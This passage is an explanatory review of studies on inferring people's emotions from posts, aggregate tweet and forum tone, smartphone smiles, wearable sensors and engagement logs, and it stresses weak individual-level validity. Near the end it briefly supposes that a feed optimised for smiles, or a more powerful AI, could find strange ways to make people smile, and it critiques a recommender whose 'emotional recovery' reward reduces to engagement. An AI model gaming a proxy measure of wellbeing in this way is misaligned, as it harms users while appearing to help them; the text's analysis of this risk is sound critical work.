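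This drop is roughly what one would expect. LIWC's scores correlated with people's ratings of their own posts at only 0.27. If word counts reflect feelings only through the tone of the posts, the expected correlation is 0.27 times 0.45, or about 0.12. The program also had few emotion words to count, since the typical Facebook post contained eight words and only one of them was on an emotion list.

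Better software can raise the 0.27, but even a perfect reading of tone would bring the final correlation only to about 0.45, unless the software also used other clues. The 0.45 may be too high, because people rating their own posts can remember how they felt when they wrote them.

People also care how they come across. Panger found that people's Facebook posts were on average more positive than their daily lives, while tweets were more negative. Facebook posts were a worse guide to negative emotion among people who were conscientious, worried about privacy or very attentive to what others expected of them. Tweets were a better guide among people who were more depressed, neurotic or introverted. A measure based on Facebook posts would therefore be especially likely to miss unhappiness in people who are careful about appearances.

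Some emotions show more in people's posts than others. After adjusting for people's habits in using rating scales, Panger found a correlation of 0.62 between loneliness in posts and loneliness in daily life on both platforms. For anger, the correlation was below 0.2, so the anger in people's posts was a poor guide to how angry they felt in daily life.

### What a correlation of 0.33 means

*The value of social media language for the assessment of wellbeing* (Sametoglu, Pelt and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 18 studies that compared estimates from social media language with survey answers. For individuals, the average correlation was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). The studies in the review measured life satisfaction most often, so this figure describes wellbeing broadly and may not hold for affect.

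At 0.33, the estimates share about 11% of their variation with the survey answers. It may be easier to imagine picking two people at random and asking the software which of them is better off. If both measures follow a bell curve, the probability that the software and the survey agree is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The arcsine is in radians. The formula gives the probability that the difference between two people's estimates has the same sign as the difference between their survey scores. It works because these differences also have a correlation of r. For r = 0.33, the probability is 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The ends of the confidence interval give 58% and 63%. A correlation of 0.45, about what Panger found for people's ratings of their own posts, gives 65%.

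Survey answers contain errors too, so the estimates may be somewhat closer to people's real wellbeing than to their survey answers. Averages over many people agree with surveys much better than individual scores do. The same meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.54 for regions, and *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* found one of 0.93 for daily mood on a news site. However, a feed that adapts to one user can't rely on averages over many people.

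### Better readers and missing information

The studies that Sametoglu and colleagues reviewed used word lists about as often as methods that learn from data. Today's large language models interpret text better than word lists do, but they can use only what the writer put in the text.

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected 7,200 real posts with text and images from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland. Participants described the event behind each post and labelled both the emotion they had felt and the emotion they had expressed. In about 10% of posts, the main emotion felt differed from the main emotion expressed. This figure probably understates the difference in ordinary use, because participants chose their posts by recalling events that had caused a particular emotion and that they had posted about. The data therefore exclude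 feelings that people never posted about.

Other people then tried to identify the expressed emotion, choosing from six. Bagdon and colleagues scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.17. The majority answer of three readers scored 0.48, and the best model scored 0.51. When the felt and expressed emotions differed, the readers' score dropped by 0.25 and the model's by 0.21.

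Readers agreed with each other more often than with the author, so models trained on readers' labels also learn the readers' shared mistakes. Bagdon and colleagues raised the model's score from 0.51 to 0.60 by replacing the post with the author's description of the event, which suggests that posts leave out some of what a reader needs. They tested only small models. A leading model might recognise expressed emotion better, but the posts would still be incomplete.

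Private messages might be more revealing, since people write them to friends and a language model can search through months of them. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026), 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour donated their Instagram messages, about 2.4 million in all. Ten large language models predicted the adolescents' answers to eight questionnaires, using messages from the month the questions covered. None of the questionnaires measured affect itself, but some were mainly about events and others were about how the adolescents experienced their relationships.

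In the most successful set-up, the predictions correlated with the answers at 0.38 for communication about mental health, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers. For the other five questionnaires, including those on support, belonging and comparing oneself with others, the correlations were between −0.23 and 0.06. The models often treated a supportive message as evidence that the adolescent felt supported, even when the adolescent had reported otherwise.

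With 80 participants, each of these correlations is imprecise. To keep the messages private, Ding and colleagues also used models that they could run on their own secure system, and these models are less capable than the leading ones. Models that interpret messages better would probably not solve the whole problem, though. If a friend writes "I'm here for you", the message is evidence that the friend offered support, but the recipient may have found it comforting, annoying or too late.

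Ding and colleagues also found that predictions can look accurate without distinguishing between people. For the tendency to compare oneself with others, predicted scores averaged 83% on a measure of closeness where 100% is an exact match, but their correlation with the real scores was −0.14. Software can get close to most people's answers by giving everybody a score near the middle. A company's emotion estimates could therefore usually be within a few points of users' own ratings and still fail to distinguish happy users from unhappy ones.

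### Differences between people and changes in one person

Software might correctly infer from Ana's gloomier writing that she is less happy than Ben, but be unable to tell whether she feels better on Thursday than on Wednesday. A feed that learns from the effects of its own choices has to detect such changes, because it needs to connect what Ana saw with how she felt afterwards.

Fisher and colleagues tried to predict how strongly 97 adolescents reported negative emotions, using 7,680 short texts the adolescents wrote in response to prompts on their phones. The predictions combined word counts, topics and ratings from GPT, OpenAI's language model. When everyone's entries were pooled, the predictions explained between 11% and 38% of the variation, depending on the emotion. Within individual adolescents, they explained an average of between 6% and 11%. For negative affect overall, they explained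 none of the variation in some adolescents and 41% in the one they fitted best.

Training a separate model for each adolescent made the errors smaller but explained no more of the variation on average. The words linked to feeling worse also differed between adolescents. One used more words about family, and another used more words about the past. GPT's ratings did better than word counts or topics alone, but explained only around 10% of the changes in a person's negative affect, a correlation of about 0.3.

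These adolescents were answering prompts, whereas *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) compared prompted and passively collected language from the same people. For two weeks, Dutch-speaking volunteers, most of them in their early twenties, rated their emotions up to ten times a day. An app logged what they typed and invited them to record a voice message about what they had done and how it made them feel. The voice messages showed the clearest correlations with momentary emotion, although the researchers had nearly four times as many stretches of typing to analyse. These correlations did not exceed 0.25. When the researchers compared people's averages, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests, though with about 60 participants they could easily have missed a modest one.

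### Asking people to describe their feelings

Software does much better when people answer a direct question in their own words. *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales* (Bång, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models scored people's written answers to questions about depression, life satisfaction and harmony in life. The scores correlated with standard questionnaires at 0.81, 0.80 and 0.85. These are close to the highest correlations possible, given the questionnaires' errors. At a correlation of 0.8, the software and the questionnaire would put two people in the same order about 80% of the time.

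A high correlation doesn't prove that a measure responds to what it is supposed to measure. Children's ages correlate strongly with their heights, but age isn't a measure of height. Bång and colleagues therefore tested causal validity, meaning whether a measure changes because the thing it measures has changed.

The researchers tried to alter people's moods by randomly assigning them to a church, a shopping mall or a park in the Swedish city of Malmö. 153 people visited in person, and another 739 watched a video of the place for a little over three minutes. Before and afterwards, everyone filled in the PANAS and answered the question "How do you feel right now?" in five short phrases.

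Bång and colleagues then tested whether a statistical model could identify from the answers which place each person had experienced. On their measure of accuracy, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They trained the model on most of the online group and tested it on the rest, where it scored 0.74 with the written phrases and 0.72 with the PANAS, a difference too small to be reliable. Among people who had visited in person, it scored 0.67 with the phrases but 0.39 with the PANAS. A score below 0.5 means that the patterns learned from the online ratings were misleading for in-person visits.

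The place could also have changed what people wrote without changing how they felt. Somebody in a mall might write "hungry" because of the smell from the food court. When Bång and colleagues removed words that could give away the location, accuracy fell only slightly, to 0.65 at the lowest. They also used a model trained on ratings of single words to score how pleasant the phrases were. Pleasantness alone distinguished the places better than the total PANAS score did, at 0.68 against 0.59 online. The same objection could still apply to the pleasantness scores, since words about a park may be pleasant in themselves.

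Some of the advantage may come from the PANAS leaving out words like "calm" and "peaceful", which people tended to write after the park. Its positive words are mostly energetic. A questionnaire with items about calm might have come closer to the written answers. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people's descriptions of their feelings can reflect a change in affect. Bång and colleagues think the method is currently better suited to studying groups than to diagnosing individuals.

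### Why posts are harder to read than answers

The participants in Malmö had already done the difficult part by noticing how they felt and putting it into words when asked. The software only had to convert their descriptions into numbers. The method is a form of self-report that uses phrases instead of ratings.

People who post choose their own subject, often something other than their feelings, and they write for friends, colleagues or strangers. They may be describing last week, joking, or passing on somebody else's bad news, or they may say nothing. When people instead answer a prompt about their feelings, it is clear whose feelings the text describes and when they occurred, and most of the words are relevant.

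The kind of text can matter more than the software. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026), 934 young adults in the United States recorded short voice diaries about their situation, thoughts and feelings, and rated their emotions at the same time. Predictions from LIWC's word categories correlated with contentment at 0.33, compared with 0.36 for predictions from a language model's numerical representation of the same words. In Panger's study of ordinary posts, LIWC's correlation was below 0.1. The two studies aren't exactly comparable, because Koch and colleagues trained a model on many LIWC categories while Panger used only the emotion scores, but the difference between their LIWC results is much larger than the difference between LIWC and the language model.

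Results are similar for other text in which people set out to describe their experiences. In *The words of our inner worlds*, participants reported on their dreams and wandering thoughts, and LIWC's emotion scores tracked their self-rated affect. In *The CareVirtue Digital Journal for Family and Friend Caregivers*, people looking after relatives or friends with dementia chose a face to show their mood whenever they posted a journal entry, and the entries' sentiment scores tended to be higher when the face showed a better mood.

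Prompting does not always produce correlations near 0.8. Koch and colleagues' predictions had correlations of only 0.37 for contentment and 0.24 for sadness, even with acoustic information added. Their participants spoke briefly, often about several things at once, and rated each emotion with a single question, which is a noisier measure than a full questionnaire about something stable like life satisfaction.

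None of these studies tested conversations with chatbots. Such conversations probably fall somewhere between posts and answers in how well they show what a person feels, because some users describe their feelings unprompted while others only want help with a spreadsheet.

A company would probably learn much more about its users' feelings by asking them to describe those feelings in a sentence or two than by analyzing their posts. But it would then be running a survey with open-ended questions, and the main attraction of inferred affect is that it doesn't require a survey.

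## What averages over days and places can and cannot show

Software that misreads many individual posts can still measure the mood of a population if its mistakes cancel out in the average. Two large studies seem to conflict on whether this happens. In Austria, the daily tone of a newspaper's online forum followed its readers' reported moods very closely. In the United States, people were less satisfied with their lives in counties where tweets contained more positive words.

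### Twenty days in Austria

For *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, Max Pellert and colleagues surveyed readers of Der Standard, an Austrian newspaper with a busy online forum. From 11 to 30 November 2020, during the second wave of Covid-19, readers could report below every article on the newspaper's website whether their mood the day before had been good, somewhat good, somewhat bad or bad. They gave 268,128 answers, about 13,000 a day. The researchers compared the daily share of good and somewhat good answers with the tone of the forum posts, which they measured by averaging scores from the German version of LIWC and a classifier trained on German text.

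The correlation was 0.93. The text also explained 70% of the variation in how much reported mood rose or fell from one day to the next.

Twenty days is a short record, though. The survey asked about "yesterday", which is ambiguous around midnight, so the researchers averaged the text over three-day windows. Neighbouring averages therefore share most of their posts, and the record contains less information than twenty independent days would. The relationship held in a regression that allows for this overlap, but no correction can show how the measure would have behaved in a quieter month.

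Pellert and colleagues then repeated the analysis with tweets by Austrian users, following a plan they had registered in advance. The correlation was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.84. It rose to 0.90 when they assumed that Twitter users reacted a day late, but they noticed the delay only after seeing the data, so 0.63 is the fairer estimate.

The newspaper's users are more often male, younger and better educated than Austrians in general, so the 0.93 correlation describes that community rather than the country. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could match answers to posts. The forum's tone followed the mood of the readership, many of whom probably never post, but the study can't show whether an individual's posts matched their mood.

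### Why averaging works

Suppose the positivity score of a post is the sum of two things: a mood that everybody shares that day, and individual noise, which covers everything else, such as the writer's own day, the subject of the post and the software's mistakes. The shared mood varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise varies from post to post with a standard deviation of 1. The average of n posts then correlates with the shared mood at:

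r = 0.1 / √(0.1² + 1²/n)

This correlation is about 0.10 for a single post and 0.995 for the average of 10,000 posts, because averaging shrinks the noise to a hundredth of its original size.

Averaging works only if the errors are independent, so that one writer's sarcasm offsets another's gushing. But some errors affect everybody at once. At Christmas, for example, people write "merry" and "happy" whatever mood they are in. Suppose these shared errors vary from day to day as much as the shared mood does, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and are unrelated to it. Then the correlation between the average and the shared mood can't rise above 0.71, however many posts the researchers collect.

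| Posts averaged | r with individual noise only | r with a shared error as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99995 | 0.71 |

The noise in this example includes things that matter a great deal to individuals. If Ana has a terrible Thursday while the country is cheerful, averaging across the country removes her misery as noise. Because the shared mood accounts for only 1% of the variation between posts, a method could measure that mood almost perfectly and still discard the information a personalised feed would need.

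### Positive words in less satisfied counties

*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared county averages from over a billion tweets and 1.73 million Gallup survey answers, both from 2009 to 2015. It covered 1,208 US counties with at least 300 survey respondents each. LIWC's positive emotion score correlated with life satisfaction at −0.21, and a score using the Hedonometer's word ratings correlated at −0.27. Both scores were also lower in counties where people reported more happiness, so comparing emotional words with a judgement about life as a whole was not the only reason for the negative correlations.

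Three very common words, "lol", "love" and "good", caused much of the trouble. They made up about a quarter of the positive words that LIWC counted, and they were more common in counties that were poorer and less happy. People write "lol" when they are amused, but also when they are flirting, being sarcastic or showing sympathy. When Jaidka and colleagues removed the three words, LIWC's correlation with happiness rose from −0.13 to 0.13, which is in the right direction but still very weak.

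The misleading positive words were most common in the South and Southeast. Some negative words were misleading in the opposite direction. "Frustrating", "embarrassing" and "critical" appeared more often in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them more. People in prosperous places also mention taxes and mortgages more, and although a tweet about a mortgage may well be a complaint, its writer usually owns a home.

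The word scores were therefore partly measuring income and education, but inversely. LIWC's positive score correlated at −0.40 with an index that combined the two. In *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities*, Mayor and Bietti also found a link with deprivation, but in the expected direction. Across about 30 million tweets, words associated with depression were more common in more deprived counties.

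Jaidka and colleagues did much better with models trained directly on the counties' tweets and survey answers. These reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64, in line with the average of 0.54 for regions in Sametoglu and colleagues' meta-analysis. Such a model can learn that the word "mortgage" goes with satisfaction, so its success is weaker evidence that tweets reveal feelings. The index of income and education alone correlated with life satisfaction at 0.59, so census data could have predicted it about as well without any tweets.

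The results barely changed when the researchers adjusted for age, gender and race, or compared counties only with others in the same state. Reweighting the Twitter users to resemble the population also made little difference, which suggests that the main problem was how people write rather than who is on Twitter. Adjusting for income and education, however, greatly weakened most associations. Some of the trained models still predicted differences in happiness between counties that income and education did not.

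Adjusting for income and education may be too strict a test. If they make people more satisfied, the adjustment removes real differences in wellbeing along with the misleading ones. Models trained on tweets from 2012 and 2013 predicted wellbeing in 2015 and 2016 almost as well. This is one of the more encouraging results, but the test may have been too easy, because rich counties mostly stay rich and a model that had learned only about income would also have passed.

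### Shared changes and lasting differences

The Austrian and American results are compatible because the Austrian one concerns fast changes that people share, and the American one concerns slow-changing differences between places. Over 20 days, the forum's users kept roughly the same incomes, education and dialect. Somebody who puts "lol" in every post raises the score by the same amount every day, so the habit can't cause changes from one day to the next. The news and the infection figures did change, and they affected many readers at once.

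Averaging a county's tweets over seven years, by contrast, largely cancels out the good and bad days and leaves lasting differences in wellbeing, age, income and ways of writing. Like the Christmas greetings, these ways of writing introduce an error that many tweets share, so collecting more tweets from a county gives a more precise picture of how its residents write but not of how they feel.

The studies differed in other ways too. The Austrian survey asked about yesterday's mood, and Pellert and colleagues had dropped "love", "good", "LOL" and a few other words from their list because earlier research had linked them to lower wellbeing. But the shorter list can't explain most of the gap. Even without its three misleading words, LIWC's positive score correlated with happiness at only 0.13 across American counties, while the shortened German list of positive words correlated with daily mood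 at 0.81 on the Austrian forum.

### Later tests in Britain and the United States

In *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large*, Garcia, Pellert and colleagues (2021) compared 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly survey by the polling company YouGov, in which about 2,000 people report how they have felt. They registered their predictions in October 2020 and checked them against the next eight months of data, which is a more demanding test than finding a correlation in existing data.

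The correlation between the share of tweets with sad words and the share of people reporting sadness held up, at 0.69 before the registration and 0.67 after it. For happiness, a trained classifier's correlation was also steady, at 0.58 and 0.55, but the correlation for LIWC's positive words fell from 0.30 to 0.04. The classifier's correlation for fear was the highest at first, at 0.79, but fell to 0.30, with a confidence interval that included zero. The earlier period included the very large jump in fear at the start of the pandemic, and one event of that size can produce a high correlation by itself.

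Garcia and colleagues point out that surveys don't agree perfectly with each other either. Two weekly polls before the 2020 US election correlated at 0.66 on support for Joe Biden and 0.53 on support for Donald Trump. By that standard, a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 is respectable, although voting intentions may have changed too little for the polls to correlate strongly.

A newer method had similarly mixed results. In *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024) trained a separate add-on to the language model Llama 3 on each of 35 weeks of tweets from 21,576 British users. They then gave each weekly version YouGov's question and recorded the probability it assigned to answers such as "happy" or "scared". The estimates for happiness, sadness and fear rose and fell with the survey. Those for optimism tended strongly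 to move in the opposite direction, as did those from a conventional classifier. Perhaps people write more hopeful messages to each other when things are going badly. The successes are not fully independent confirmation, because the survey is the same one that Garcia and colleagues used and the study periods overlap.

*Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) estimated anxiety and depression in the United States from about a billion tweets. In 2020, its weekly national estimates of anxiety correlated at 0.67 with the worry people reported to Gallup, and its estimates of depression correlated at 0.34 with reported sadness. Agreement was weaker for individual counties.

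The county estimates were nevertheless very reliable, in the sense that different sets of users from the same county produced nearly the same result. With 200 users in a week, reliability reached 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But people from the same county share ways of writing, so an error caused by those habits would affect both sets equally, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

### Comparing countries

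Most of this research uses English, and its findings don't always hold in other languages. In the British study and the American counties, negative words were more reliable than positive ones. On the Austrian forum, LIWC's negative words had a correlation of only 0.03 with reported mood, while positive words did well. Pellert and colleagues suspect that Austrians swear and complain in dialect, which the German word list doesn't cover.

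Comparisons between countries are affected by differences in language as well as in income and custom. The broadest test so far uses an international version of *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index*. To build the index, researchers had a small language model rate tweets for happiness, loneliness, financial worry and dozens of other things. A place's happiness score is the average over tweets that express happiness or sadness, so it leaves out people who write about neither. The researchers therefore describe the index as measuring what people tend to express, not how many people are happy.

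*Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compared well-being inferred from about 277 million tweets with World Values Survey responses in 30 countries. The tweet measure combined scores for happiness, life satisfaction, inner peace, depression and anxiety. The survey measure combined happiness, life satisfaction and how much control people felt they had over their lives. The two measures correlated at 0.25, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.58. Leaving out Greece alone raised the correlation to 0.41.

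The five tweet scores nevertheless agreed almost perfectly with each other. Iacus and colleagues don't regard the weak correlation as a failure, because they think tweets and surveys capture partly different aspects of wellbeing. They note that the correlation was 0.58 for religious belief, where the survey questions and the tweets were closer in content. They may be right, but both measures included happiness and life satisfaction. Users who geotag their tweets also differ from the rest of the population, perhaps in different ways in each country, and collecting more tweets doesn't correct for that. With only 30 countries, the true correlation could be anything from zero to fairly strong. A company with users worldwide would have little basis for concluding from their posts that one country's users were happier than another's.

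### Why group results don't apply to individuals

Jaidka and colleagues also tested their methods on individuals. They recruited 2,321 American Facebook users who had each written at least 100 posts and asked them the same questions as Gallup. LIWC's positive score, which had correlated negatively with life satisfaction across counties, had a barely detectable positive correlation (0.04) with wellbeing among individuals. The trained models' correlations were in the expected direction, but all were below 0.25.

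A correlation across groups can differ in both size and direction from the correlation across individuals. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using 1930 US census figures. About 10% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States, so the correlation between being an immigrant and being illiterate was 0.118. Across states, however, the correlation between the percentage of immigrants and the percentage of illiterate people was −0.526, because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the existing residents were more literate. Someone with only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than other Americans.

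Robinson also worked out how the correlations are related. In the simple case where the same share s of the variation in both measures lies between places, the formula becomes:

r for individuals = s × (r between places) + (1 − s) × (average r within places)

Suppose differences between counties account for 2% of the variation in people's wellbeing and 2% of the variation in their tweets. A correlation of 0.64 between county averages then contributes only 0.013 to the correlation for individuals. Nearly all of the rest depends on how tweets and wellbeing are correlated among people in the same county, which the county averages don't show.

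A correlation across people can be just as misleading about changes within one person. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* compared correlations across people with correlations within each person over time, using data from studies that measured many people repeatedly. The variance was up to four times as large in individuals as in groups. Even if cheerful language goes with good moods on average, it may not for some people, and a feed that adapts to each user would keep inferring their moods incorrectly.

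Even the successful national measures may work partly because people tweet about other people's feelings. Garcia and colleagues found words like "she" and "them" in 27% of British tweets that contained sad words, compared with 17% of those that didn't. A woman who tweets that her brother is heartbroken adds useful information to an estimate of the nation's sadness, and perhaps represents someone who isn't on Twitter. But a feed that treated her tweet as a report of her own mood would be responding to her brother's feelings instead of hers.

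A company could compare two feeds without relying on any one user's score. It could randomly assign a million users to each feed and keep the one whose users wrote more cheerful posts on average. Random assignment would give both groups nearly the same mix of incomes and dialects, and with so many people, errors in individual scores would almost entirely average out. This is much better than scoring one user at a time, but none of these studies tried it. The comparison would still be misleading if one of the feeds changed how people wrote without changing how they felt.

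## Emotion read from faces, sensors and engagement logs

Phones collect a lot of information about people who never post. The camera can film their faces, motion and location sensors record how much they move and where they go, and an app's logs show what they watched and for how long. A smartwatch also records heart rate and sleep. People don't compose these traces for an audience, so the traces might show feelings that posts leave out.

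### Smiles in front of the phone

In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, Poh, Liao and colleagues at Google (2025) analysed 405,448 short videos of 233 American adults. For a week, software on the participants' own phones filmed their faces in the minutes after they unlocked the screen. Participants reviewed the clips and could delete any before uploading the rest. They had joined a project on measuring heart rate and didn't know anyone would study their smiles, so they had little reason to fake them.

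A neural network estimated the probability that each face was smiling. Smiling was lowest on Monday and highest on Sunday. Poh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between this pattern and the happiness Americans reported to Gallup on each day of the week.

That figure rests on seven pairs of numbers, one for each day of the week. Even if the seven days count as independent observations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.99. More seriously, anything that differs between working days and weekends, such as how late people sleep, could correlate strongly with the same poll. A correlation of 0.80 between smiling and mood across hours of the day has a similar weakness.

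The people who answered Gallup's survey were also not the people on camera. The main results include no comparison with the participants' own reports of their mood, so they can't show whether someone who smiled more on Tuesday than on Wednesday felt better on Tuesday. The 90.8% accuracy that Poh and colleagues report measures only how often the network agreed with human raters about whether a photograph showed a smile.

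Participants smiled slightly more on days when they walked more and got more light, which is consistent with smiles following mood. But they might also have smiled more because they spent those days with other people. Poh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what was on the screen. If funny videos caused many of the smiles, a feed algorithm trained to increase smiling would learn to show more of them, and a much more powerful AI might find stranger ways to make people smile.

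### How closely faces match feelings

Psychologists have argued for decades about how reliably faces reveal emotion. According to basic emotion theory, which Paul Ekman made famous, emotions such as anger, fear and happiness each have a characteristic expression shared across cultures. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and concluded that the link between expression and emotion is too weak to infer an emotion reliably from a face alone. On average, people scowled only about 30% of the time when angry. They also scowl when concentrating or after hearing a bad joke.

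Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols combined studies of six emotions in 2021 and found an even looser match between emotion and expression. The complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time, or 23% counting partial expressions. The correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it was 0.30.

Zachary Witkower, Nicholas Rule and Jessica Tracy, who defend basic emotions, replied in 2023 that emotions do reliably occur with the predicted expressions, because the associations in these numbers are clearly above zero. Ekman had long argued that people hide or exaggerate expressions depending on who they are with, which would weaken the match between emotion and expression even if the predicted expressions exist.

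In the defenders' largest study, in 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found 16 facial expressions that tended to appear in similar situations, such as weddings and sporting events, around the world. Barrett pointed out that the software had learned its emotion categories from English-speaking raters in India. The researchers also had not asked the people in the videos what they felt.

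Both sides of the debate over whether expressions are universal accept that people often feel an emotion without showing it, so someone designing a feed doesn't need to settle that debate. Suppose people smile in 40% of their happy moments and 10% of their other moments, and half of all moments are happy. Then 80% of smiles come from happy people, so a smile is fairly good evidence of happiness. But 40% of unsmiling moments are happy too, so software that treated a straight face as a sign of unhappiness would often be wrong.

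Company also affects smiling. In 1979, Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston reported that bowlers smiled much more when they turned to their friends than when they faced the pins, even after a good score. Poh and colleagues argue that filming people alone with their phones avoids polite smiles. This is probably right, but if people smile mostly at each other, the method will also miss a lot of happiness.

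### Predicting mood from phones and watches

Participants in studies of phone and watch sensors usually also report how they feel, which provides the comparison missing from the smile study. *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) followed 282 students at a Korean university, in separate groups in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The students wore Fitbits, ran a sensing app on their phones and answered 53,139 short questionnaires about how they felt at that moment.

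Zhang and colleagues tested whether software could tell higher ratings from lower ones. They measured its performance with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen moment with a high rating a higher score than a randomly chosen moment with a low rating. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the software predicted | Later moments, same people | New people, same year | A different year's group |
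|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant or unpleasant feeling | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Stress | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Energy | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The best model ranked a pleasant moment above an unpleasant one only about 60% of the time, even when trained on the person's own earlier data. Time alone can't explain the low scores in the last column, since the participants, devices and procedures also differed between years. But a company would face similar changes whenever people bought new phones or it updated its app.

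Models that infer mood from phone data also have difficulty working across countries. In *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data*, Kalpande, Shirke and Lone (2026) used phone data from students in six countries to predict whether their mood was positive, neutral or negative. Models trained on the pooled data mostly stayed below an AUROC of 0.55 for new people in India, Mexico, Paraguay and the UK, and reached about 0.6 in Denmark and China. A system that adapted to each country averaged 0.744, but only about 0.52 in China.

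This is the most encouraging result for phone sensing, but it has limitations. The adapted system had already learned from other students in the country where it was tested, so the result doesn't show how well it would work in a new country. It could also use sensors that were missing in some countries, which the pooled models could not. The researchers also seem to have chosen its settings by comparing scores on the same evaluation, which tends to inflate the best score. The analysis included 167 people, only 17 of them in Denmark.

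High accuracy can also come from recognising the person instead of the mood. Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, collected daily ratings and iPhone data from 24 students for up to a year. Software trained on other days from the same students explained 38% of the variation in their happiness. For students who were not in the training data, it explained between −11% and 1% of the variation, depending on the feeling. A negative figure means guessing the average for everyone would have been more accurate.

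This seems to be because some students were usually happier than others, and they could be identified from their phone habits. Knowing only which student had answered explained between 17% and 50% of the variation across the five feelings. Adding all the sensor data changed the range to 18% to 49%, so the sensors contributed almost nothing. With only 24 students, the test on new people was hard, and a larger study might find a small effect.

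Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning*, found a similar dependence on identity when they forecast symptoms of anxiety and depression in 215 American students. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.58, averaged over four levels of severity, when given the students' identities. Without that information, their deep-learning models' scores fell by 0.29 to 0.36. One fell to 0.18, about what it would have scored by classifying everyone as normal.

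People differ, so what a model learns from one person is hard to apply to another. *PULSE* (2026), which describes an AI system for supporting cancer survivors, gives the example that 500 steps may mean different things for people who usually walk different amounts. A feed could learn each user's habits, but it would need that user's own mood reports to learn how those habits relate to mood.

Stress scores from watches only weakly track the stress people report. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, had 781 students in the Netherlands wear Garmin watches for nearly three months and answer four surveys a day. When a student's reported stress rose by one standard deviation, the watch's stress score rose by only 0.026 standard deviations. For a substantial number of students, the estimated relationship was negative.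 The association was stronger for sleep, at 0.26 between how long the watch recorded students sleeping and how well they said they had slept.

Garmin calculates its stress score from the heartbeat, which changes with excitement, coffee and climbing stairs as well as with worry. The calculation may also discard useful information. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), plain heart rate was more closely associated with reported stress than Garmin's score was.

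Better sensors may not help much. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (Harry, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2026) describes a student whose smart ring shows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is an overdue paper, a lost friendship or a cold.

A company might do better by predicting something closer to its own product. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) tested whether models could predict which social media sessions people would regret. Using phone and smartwatch data together, the models reached the study's threshold for usable accuracy, 0.70 on the same scale as AUROC, for five of 19 people. Adding the watch data to the phone data raised average accuracy by only 0.008. Regret is a judgement users made themselves, though it isn't affect, and the phone data seems to have helped predict it for a few of them.

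### A recommender that defines happiness as engagement

The video feed that Jain and colleagues designed to help users recover from bad moods doesn't use cameras or watches. It infers emotion from engagement. Jain and colleagues report that it cut the average number of days users spent in negative emotional states from 5.22 to 2.14, with only a 2.25% loss of engagement. However, the users are simulated and the emotions are names for patterns in their viewing, as the steps show:

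1. A program draws each user's daily watching time, scrolling time, likes and comments from probability distributions.
2. An algorithm sorts the days into five groups with similar activity, and the researchers give each group a name. Days with "high interaction, consistent viewing" become "happy", and days of passive use with low engagement become "disappointed". A sharp drop in engagement counts as "stressed".
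3. A second model learns to predict these names from the activity data. It is right 98.3% of the time, which isn't surprising, because the names came from the same data.
4. The recommender gets a reward when the predicted name changes from a negative emotion to a neutral or positive one.

The last step rewards the change described as "the user recovered from disappointment and became happy", which is defined as going from passive use of the app to watching steadily and interacting a lot. A person could meet this definition while miserable. If Ana couldn't sleep after an argument and spent three hours watching and liking videos, the system would label her day "happy". If she spent the next evening laughing with her sister and never opened the app, it would label her "churned", the industry's word for a customer who has left.

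The full reward has two more parts:

reward = engagement + α × emotional recovery + β × improvement in the causes of emotion

The engagement part counts watching and scrolling directly. For the last part, Jain and colleagues used an algorithm to look for causes of the emotion labels. The top three it found for being "happy" the next day were watching time, scrolling time and a rise in engagement. All three parts can therefore reward the recommender for increasing engagement.

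One of the researchers' tests fits this reading. When they removed the engagement part of the reward, users' engagement score stayed at 0.188. This would make sense if the other parts already rewarded engagement, but it could also mean that changing the reward had little effect on what the recommender learned.

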